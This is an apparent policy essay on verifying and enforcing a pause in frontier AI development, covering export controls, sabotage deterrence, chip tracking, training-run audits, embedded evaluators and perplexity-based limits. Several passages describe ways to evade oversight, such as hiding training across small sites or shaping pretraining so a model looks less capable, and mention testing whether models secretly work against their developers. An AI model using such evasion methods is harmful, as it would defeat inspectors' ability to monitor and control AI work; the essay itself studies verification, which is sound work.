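| June export controls | Commerce Department | Use of a model by foreign nationals, for as long as officials choose |
| September accord | Companies and their auditors | Nothing directly |
| MONITOR Act (proposed) | Regulator in the Commerce Department | Release, until the regulator approves |
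| SAFE AI Act (proposed) | Regulator in the Commerce Department | Release, internal use and growth in capability |

A civilian department controls the two measures that could slow AI development most. It also houses the government's civilian testing centre, which has a budget of about $10 million a year, an eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre has had no permanent head since a director resigned after a few months, and officials recently asked it to report informally to a White House office, according to América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. Critics fear that the White House could soften the centre's findings, while others hope that the connection will bring it more money.

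Much of the vetting is also secret. The NSA's benchmarks are classified, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House has not published the testing framework it completed in August. Hiding test questions from hackers and from the companies being tested makes sense, but the same secrecy would hide any American restraint from China.

### Security that slows the work

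Some restraint is a side effect of secrecy. Protecting a model from a foreign intelligence service means vetting staff, limiting who can see the code, and isolating computers from the internet, all of which slows research. Aschenbrenner thought the security was well worth the delay, because a thief who copied the weights of an automated AI researcher could wipe out the American lead at once.

A rough calculation shows when strict security would protect the American lead in AI. Suppose it makes American research 10 percent slower while China continues at full speed. The United States then loses 1.2 months of its lead each year. If a theft would erase a seven-month lead, security protects the lead on balance when it lowers the yearly chance of theft by more than 17 percentage points (1.2 / 7). With a 14-month lead, a reduction of 9 points is enough. A thief would still need chips to run a stolen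 model, so a theft might not erase the whole lead. The thresholds would then be somewhat higher.

Security of this kind helps anyone who wants a pause, because a leading developer can use its lead for safety work only if nobody steals its technology first. Anthropic's delay in November was partly to protect its model weights. However, security that keeps out spies also keeps out foreign inspectors, so governments that hope to reach an agreement later would have to design it to allow inspection.

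### Defence officials and arms control

Defence officials have helped bring about some of the most important limits on weapons. In 1967 Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, urged the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to limit missile defences, arguing that each side would respond to the other's defences by building more missiles. Kosygin refused, but the two countries signed a treaty limiting missile defences five years later. In 1969 another defence secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for the review that led President Nixon to end the American offensive biological weapons programme.

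Military leaders were less willing to accept limits that would take away something they wanted. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, accepted the 1963 test ban only on conditions, including a vigorous programme of underground tests, and the United States kept testing underground for almost thirty years. The Joint Chiefs also argued for keeping some capacity for biological warfare, but Nixon gave it up. The military lost little by this because nuclear weapons already deterred attacks.

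By that pattern, security officials would readily support a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons, the lowest of Amodei's four levels. They might accept a speed limit if it also bound China and they could verify compliance. They would probably resist a full pause, because AI is useful to them in a way that anthrax was not.

Officials also became more willing to accept limits after a serious scare. Ferguson compares the present to the late 1950s and early 1960s and wants a rapid move to a détente based on AI arms control. In his account, the Cuban Missile Crisis brought the world to the brink of catastrophe, and limits on weapons and tests followed. The test ban came ten months after the crisis. This suggests that security institutions can change their position, but it is less encouraging for people who want a pause before the first disaster, since an AI that has escaped control may not leave ten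 months for negotiations.

### China's security institutions

China began vetting models before the United States did. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Its officials care mainly about political content, such as what a chatbot will write about the Communist Party. The rule exempts models that companies use only internally, so, like the NSA's review, it can delay a release without slowing the research behind it.

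China's security services also seem to want to keep Chinese researchers' knowledge in the country. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, for fear they might give away secrets. Restrictions like these may slow Chinese companies a little by cutting them off from foreign colleagues. They also make it harder for Americans to learn informally whether a Chinese laboratory has changed course.

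Much less is known about the armed forces. The Chinese military has said since at least 2019 that war is becoming "intelligentized", which suggests that its generals want more AI, as their American counterparts do. But they may have less influence than American generals. Xi commands the armed forces through the Central Military Commission and has removed most of its other members, including Zhang Youxia, the most senior general, whom the authorities placed under investigation in January 2026. The generals would be in a poor position to oppose a slowdown if Xi decided on one, and would be unlikely to restrain him if he decided to race.

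### Threatening to sabotage a rival

Security institutions could also limit a rival's AI without its consent. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state sought AI that would let it dominate the others, the other states would sabotage the project, first through covert interference and, if nothing else worked, through physical attacks on data centres. The expectation of sabotage would deter every state from trying.

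In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman treat a rival's temptation to attack as a reason not to start a race. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the same threat, if clear enough, will keep the peace. They reject both a government project to win outright and a voluntary moratorium that nobody could enforce, and want states to go on competing below the level that would provoke an attack.

Critics doubt that the comparison with nuclear weapons holds. A missile launch is unmistakable, whereas AI improves gradually and nobody has agreed which step would justify an attack. Destroying a building would not destroy the ideas and software that research also depends on. A nuclear-armed state whose data centres were attacked might retaliate in ways that neither side intended. *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND,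 questions the plan's stability.

Sabotage could lengthen a pause if it worked. If the United States stopped while seven months ahead and China continued in secret, China would normally catch up in seven months. If American sabotage set China back three months in every six, catching up would take about 14 months. If it set China back six months in every six, China would never catch up. A credible threat of sabotage would also make winning less valuable, since the winner might not keep what it had won, and in Roussel's model that makes it easier for both sides to pause.

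Past sabotage has delayed programmes without ending them, and it has sometimes made the target try harder. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor led Saddam Hussein to start a secret nuclear weapons programme with far more money and people. An AI developer that expected sabotage would have similar reasons to spread its chips over many sites, hide its best models and finish quickly.

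Whether the threat shortens or lengthens a pause therefore depends largely on whether the rivals have already agreed on limits. If they have, each knows what would count as a breach, and the threat gives both a reason to keep the agreement. If they haven't, each has to guess how far the other will let it go, and the safest course may be to build in secret as fast as possible. To threaten to stop a rival's project, a government would also need to know what the rival was building.

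## Whether a long pause could be checked and enforced

A government can't punish a rival for a secret AI project it hasn't found. If both governments have agreed to pause, how long each can safely do so also depends on how much it can find out about what the other is doing.

The formula for how long a lead lasts, T = (L − M) / (r − s), also works for an agreement if r is the fastest speed at which a rival could keep working without being detected. Suppose the United States has stopped completely with a seven-month lead and wants to keep three months of it. If nobody could monitor Chinese companies, they might be working at full speed, and the United States could be sure of keeping that much for only four months. If inspectors would notice anything faster than a quarter of normal speed, it could stay stopped for 16 months. If they would notice anything faster than a twentieth, it could do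 so for 80 months, or almost seven years. A long pause could therefore hold even if inspectors missed some cheating, as long as the work they missed was slow.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) plans its inspections by similar reasoning. A state could turn separated plutonium into a bomb within weeks, so the agency aims to detect the loss of a bomb's worth within a month. Low-enriched uranium needs much more processing, so the agency allows itself a year to detect a loss.

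### Chips and data centres

Advanced chips are the easiest thing to count because very few factories make them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces nearly all the AI chips that Nvidia, AMD and Google design, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Inspectors could compare a factory's output with its sales records and with the stocks that buyers declare. American officials already do part of this to enforce export controls, but with poor results. Smugglers have brought chips into China, and TSMC has made chips for a Huawei proxy.

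Small errors in counting chips would matter. An Nvidia H100, the chip that analysts often use as a unit of compute, performs about 10^22 operations a year if it runs at a third of its maximum speed. Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, one of the largest models of 2025, so 50,000 H100s could train it again in a year. If inspectors lost track of 1 percent of the 8.8 million H100 equivalents that IFP expects China to have by the end of 2027, the missing chips could train a model like Grok 4 in about seven months. Grok 4 would be far behind the frontier by then, and a secret project would also need chips for experiments, but a pause lasting years would have to work despite errors of this size.

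Inspectors could also estimate where a chip is by timing its replies. A computer at a known location sends the chip a coded request, and the chip replies. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the request can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away. That is precise enough to reveal that a chip sold to Malaysia is in northern China. In December 2025 Nvidia said it was building optional software of this kind. Mowshowitz lists the Chip Security Act, which would require such checks on exported chips, among the three bills that Amodei supports.

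Intelligence agencies can already spot large data centres in satellite images by their cooling equipment and electrical substations. Outsiders can too. Epoch AI estimates the size of the biggest American sites from satellite images and building permits. How much a satellite would reveal depends on the size of the training run, since each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts of electricity, including its share of the server and the cooling.

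| Size of training run | H100s needed to finish in a year | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | 100 | 0.14 megawatts |
| 10^25 operations | 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts |
| 10^26 operations | 10,000 | 14 megawatts |
| 10^27 operations | 100,000 | 140 megawatts |

A site that draws 140 megawatts is hard to hide, but one that draws 1.4 megawatts uses about as much power as a large office building, so nobody would find it by satellite. A cheater could also split a training run between several small sites. In 2024 Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on machines spread over three continents. That model was tiny by frontier standards, and splitting a run wastes some compute, but the methods are improving.

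### What the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out whether the chips are training a forbidden model or serving customers. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) looked for ways to do this without exposing company secrets, for work that uses thousands of advanced chips. They found six largely independent approaches. One relies on security features inside the chips, two attach separate monitoring devices to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Each approach can fail, but a cheater would have to defeat all six at once.

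A monitoring device might record how much data the chips exchange. Chips that train a large model together have to share their results constantly, so their traffic looks different from that of chips answering customers' questions. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed another method, in which a developer must save copies of the model at regular intervals during training. Inspectors then repeat a small random sample of the stretches between copies and check whether they get the same result. If a developer falsified 5 percent of the stretches, inspectors who repeated 60 of them would have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one. They could do this on sealed computers that report only whether the results match, so that no foreign official sees the code.

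These methods are much less ready than satellites. Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI, but that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the tools. The devices would also cover only the chips a country had declared, so inspectors would need an accurate count of chip production to find the rest.

### Missiles and speedometers

Amodei's model for a speed limit on recursive self-improvement is the 1972 SALT freeze on missile launchers. The United States and the Soviet Union each checked the freeze with their own satellites, so neither had to admit inspectors. Each also promised not to hide its launchers or interfere with the other's satellites.

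In The New Indian Express, Aditya Sinha argues that satellites can count missiles but "a rate of self-improvement cannot be counted from anywhere". From outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one where it is answering users' questions. Sinha adds that the 1963 test ban allowed underground nuclear tests because nobody could reliably detect them from a distance. By the same standard, he thinks, Amodei's speed limit needs "a speedometer nobody has built".

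The objection is right about satellites, and Anthropic largely concedes it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes the company as writing that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that their inputs have many other uses. A speed limit would therefore need inspectors inside the laboratories.

METR gave a rough estimate that Anthropic was moving at 1.9 times its old pace, with a range of 1.3 to 3. If a treaty had limited Anthropic to 1.5 times its old pace, METR couldn't have told whether the company was within the limit or moving twice as fast as permitted.

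The measured speedup also depends heavily on what the company discloses. Anthropic put it at 1.5 times or more when it released Claude Opus 5.5 and, according to Infobae, at 1.7 times in the technical document for a later model, Haiku 5.5. Both figures came before METR counted the unreleased models. Employees guessed in informal polls that the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration" then under way. A regulator who relied on the company's public account would have based the limit on too low a figure.

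Inspectors could more easily check compliance with a specific rule, such as Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model in AI research. Computer logs would show when training ended and who used the model, but would be less clear about the purpose of each use. For example, an engineer might ask the model to fix a bug in software that the company uses both to serve customers and to train the model's successor. Inspectors would also have to decide which models advance the frontier, since the rule covers only those.

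Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls a 14-day wait far too short. If it takes six more generations of Claude to reach the most dangerous capabilities, as he supposes, the waits would total 84 days. The experiment could still help anyone planning a longer wait, because checking a 14-day rule raises much the same difficulties as checking a 90-day one.

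### How much access the inspectors get

Amodei calls embedded evaluators "the key step for *verifiability*" of any promise to slow down. In September, he and Altman both promised to give such evaluators access like an employee's.

Anthropic has come closer to keeping the promise. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that by mid-October six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can demand narrow redactions, but METR may question these publicly without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators get less. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, needs the company's approval to publish.

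OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other research groups on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying they will get some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research, which specialises in detecting deceptive models, will send a team of six for four months to test whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company.

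The agreements give assessors much less access than an employee has. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them without OpenAI's advance approval. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet, that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* adds that Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

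Mowshowitz praises the choice of evaluators but concludes that OpenAI hasn't met Altman's commitment. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher, because OpenAI controls much of what the assessors may investigate and offers each different terms.

Checking a pause would require different access from what these arrangements provide, since they are for finding out whether models are dangerous. An inspector would need a complete list of training runs and permission to talk to anybody, because a company with a secret project would be unlikely to put the people working on it on the approved list. Four months of access would also be too short to check a pause of several years. Even at Anthropic, METR's staff may not see the design of the models, and many of the improvements that a long pause would have to restrict are changes to that design.

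The inspectors would also have far more material than they could read. After the attack on Hugging Face, METR's two investigators and a colleague from another nonprofit spent only six days at OpenAI. They left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

Sinha notes that bank examiners work for the supervisor, whereas an AI company invites and contracts its embedded evaluators. Sacks and others have also objected to METR's ties with Anthropic. METR accepts no payment from AI companies, according to KSL, though they let it use their models for free. A government could avoid the problem by employing or choosing the evaluators itself. In a pause agreed between countries, each side would want its own inspectors. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, American inspectors lived beside a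 missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, for 13 years and checked what left it, while their Soviet counterparts did the same in Utah.

### How long a limit on compute would hold

Work on better algorithms would be the hardest part of a pause to check. A researcher can think of a new algorithm at home and test it on a modest number of chips, which neither satellites nor monitoring devices would pick up. Inspectors would have to rely on interviews and whistleblowers, who can take a long time to come forward. Western governments learned the scale of the secret Soviet biological weapons programme only in 1989, when the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected, 17 years after the treaty banning such weapons.

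Suppose a treaty limits the size of training runs but can't stop algorithms from improving. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance was falling about threefold a year. If a dangerous model would need c times the permitted compute with today's methods, and algorithms improve by a factor of g each year, a developer can build it within the limit after

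ln c / ln g

years, where ln is the natural logarithm. With threefold improvement, a permitted run matches one ten times larger after 2.1 years and one a hundred times larger after 4.2 years.

| Improvement in algorithms per year | Years to match a run 10 times larger | Years to match a run 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| 3 times | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 5 times | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| 9 times | 1.0 | 2.1 |
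| 28 times | 0.7 | 1.4 |

The first and third rows are about the lower and upper ends of Epoch's range. The fourth shows what would happen if algorithms improved ninefold each year, which is two years of progress at the estimated threefold rate (3 × 3 = 9).

The last row is an extreme reading of METR's study. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's speedup. Suppose compute was growing fourfold a year and algorithms were improving threefold, for a combined twelvefold gain. Progress 1.9 times as fast would then mean a gain of about 112-fold a year (12^1.9). If compute still provided only a factor of 4, algorithms would have to provide a factor of 28. That is probably too high, partly because METR's measure may overstate the real improvement. A limit on compute would also slow algorithmic progress, because researchers need chips for their experiments.

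Making the compute limit ten times stricter adds only 2.1 years to a pause if algorithmic efficiency keeps improving threefold a year. The draft agreement that would halt development until it is safe bans training runs above 10^24 operations, about one five-hundredth of what Grok 4 used. At the threefold rate, that limit would keep a model like Grok 4 out of reach for five to six years, but the pause might need to last decades. The draft's ban on algorithmic research would have to provide the remaining time.

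Better algorithms also make cheating easier to hide. Suppose inspectors can find any secret cluster of more than 10,000 H100s, and a dangerous model would need 10^28 operations with today's methods. A cluster just under that size could perform 10^26 operations in a year, a hundredth of what is needed. Algorithms would close that gap in about four years if their efficiency tripled each year, and in about two if it improved ninefold each year. After that, a cheater could train the model in a year without being noticed. If inspectors could find clusters a tenth as large, the agreement would last about two years longer at the threefold rate.

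The same reasoning applies to a cruder agreement that freezes each country's training compute at its present level, which might be the easiest limit to check. If compute normally grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold, a freeze would cut the rate of progress to about 44 percent of what it would otherwise be. If algorithms were improving 28-fold, the freeze would cut it only to about 71 percent. A compute freeze therefore achieves less as AI does more of the research and speeds up algorithmic progress.

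### Perplexity as a shared measure

A limit on results would be harder than a limit on compute to get around with better algorithms. Jakub Pachocki proposed a limit on results in November 2026, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. During pretraining a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), and perplexity measures how uncertain it remains about that token. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as unsure, on average, as someone choosing between two equally likely options, so a lower score is better. OpenAI reports the logarithm of this number, measured on text the model didn't see in training.

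The table converts OpenAI's scores into the probability that a model typically gives to the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Probability given to the correct token | What OpenAI associates with the score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4, which could usefully reason step by step |
| 0.76 | 47% | A model that began solving open problems in mathematics |
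| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | New abilities that Pachocki expects but can't predict |

Pachocki wants developers to agree not to go beyond a certain perplexity score until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's practice of reading the reasoning a model writes out. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, agreed that the first threshold should depend on whether people can monitor the models. They would use perplexity alongside other tests. OpenAI hasn't proposed a number or a date for the first limit, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

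Perplexity would be a convenient limit in some ways. A developer can watch the score fall during a training run and stop when it reaches the threshold. The limit also applies whether the score fell because of more chips or better ideas, which is why a METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* preferred perplexity to compute alone.

Pachocki admits four weaknesses, the most serious being that perplexity doesn't reflect improvements made after pretraining. Reasoning step by step makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, although OpenAI released it almost three years later. A limit set at GPT-4's score in 2023 would therefore have done little to delay the reasoning models that followed. SALT left a similar gap by not limiting warheads.

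Different companies' scores also aren't comparable. OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code, which most rivals can't use as a test. OpenAI gave Microsoft permission to use it, and Microsoft reported 0.819 for one of its models, about the same as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Companies also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, but one divides it into 25 tokens and the other into 20. If the first model's log-perplexity is 0.8, the second's is 1.0, because the same total uncertainty is spread over fewer tokens. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested measuring uncertainty per byte of text instead, which would remove this problem.

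Pachocki also concedes that perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task people care about. His remaining worry is that some of the text is inherently unpredictable, so perplexity can't fall below some unknown minimum. Near that minimum, smaller drops in perplexity would mean larger gains in ability, so evenly spaced limits would allow larger and larger gains.

A limit would also give companies a reason to make their models look less capable than they are. A developer whose model was about to reach a limit measured on computer code could leave most code out of pretraining and teach the model to program afterwards. Inspectors would need to see the training data to prevent this. Separately, Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that the recent acceleration in OpenAI's figures may partly be an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely, but possible because OpenAI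 tested its models on little text.

Anthropic hadn't published comparable scores by early December. Mowshowitz says the company prefers to test what models can do. He thinks securities law may prevent it from releasing the scores until 14 December, when the quiet period after its stock market listing ends.

### Penalties for breaking an agreement

The fines in existing AI laws would hardly deter a company that expected to gain months on its rivals. California's law on frontier AI caps fines at $1 million per violation, about eight minutes of revenue for Anthropic at its latest rate. The European Union can fine a provider of general-purpose models 3 percent of its annual worldwide revenue, or about eleven days' worth.

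Taking away the advantage a company gained by breaking the rules would work better. A regulator could ban the company from using or selling any model it trained in breach of the rules, or order it to delete the model. The Federal Trade Commission has already made companies delete algorithms built with improperly obtained personal data. But deleting a model would not erase what its developers had learned, so a regulator might also make the company wait until its rivals caught up.

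No authority can force the United States or China to keep to a pause. If one of them broke it, the obvious response would be for the other to restart, but it would first have to be sure that there was a breach. In 1983 American satellites found a large Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, which the United States said violated the treaty limiting missile defences. The Soviet government denied this for years and admitted the violation only in 1989. If the United States could stay paused for only 16 months, it couldn't spend six years arguing about a breach. An AI agreement would need to settle in advance what each side may do while inspectors investigate, such as resuming work at half speed if there is no answer after 30 days.

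Chips could also enforce an agreement automatically. Engineers could design them to stop working unless they regularly received a new code, which the inspectors would withhold from a country that broke the rules. But whoever issued the codes could shut down much of another country's economy. China already distrusts such features. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking and remote shutdown functions in the H20 chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had them. Baker and colleagues warn that verification needs safeguards against abuse and concentrated power. A system that required both governments to approve each new code would be safer, though either could then stop all AI work by refusing.

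### What preparation would cost in time

Anthropic says that earlier verification regimes "took decades to build both the infrastructure and the trust", and that there isn't that much time with AI. Negotiations over the INF Treaty took six years, from 1981 to 1987, many times longer than the American lead in AI.

Governments could begin checking a pause almost at once, using satellites and declarations of chips and data centres. Embedding evaluators doesn't take long either, if a company is willing. Anthropic had METR's staff in place about a month after Amodei promised to embed evaluators. Attaching devices to millions of existing chips would take much longer, because engineers still have to finish the devices and convince both countries that neither has tampered with them.

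New chips with built-in security features would take longest to design but might then spread quickly. If total compute doubled every year, chips made after the change would provide half of it after one year and three quarters after two. But an agreement that also stopped chip production would leave the old, unmonitored chips in use. It might be better to let factories keep making monitored chips to replace the old ones, so that total compute stays the same while the share inspectors can monitor grows.

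If monitoring devices needed two years of work, two countries that waited for them before slowing down would race for two more years. They could instead stop large training runs immediately and rely on crude checks until the devices were ready. If those checks would reveal anything faster than a quarter of normal speed, a rival cheating below that limit would need at least 16 of the 24 months to close the American lead in the earlier example. If the devices were already eight months along when the countries signed, the lead would last the whole wait.
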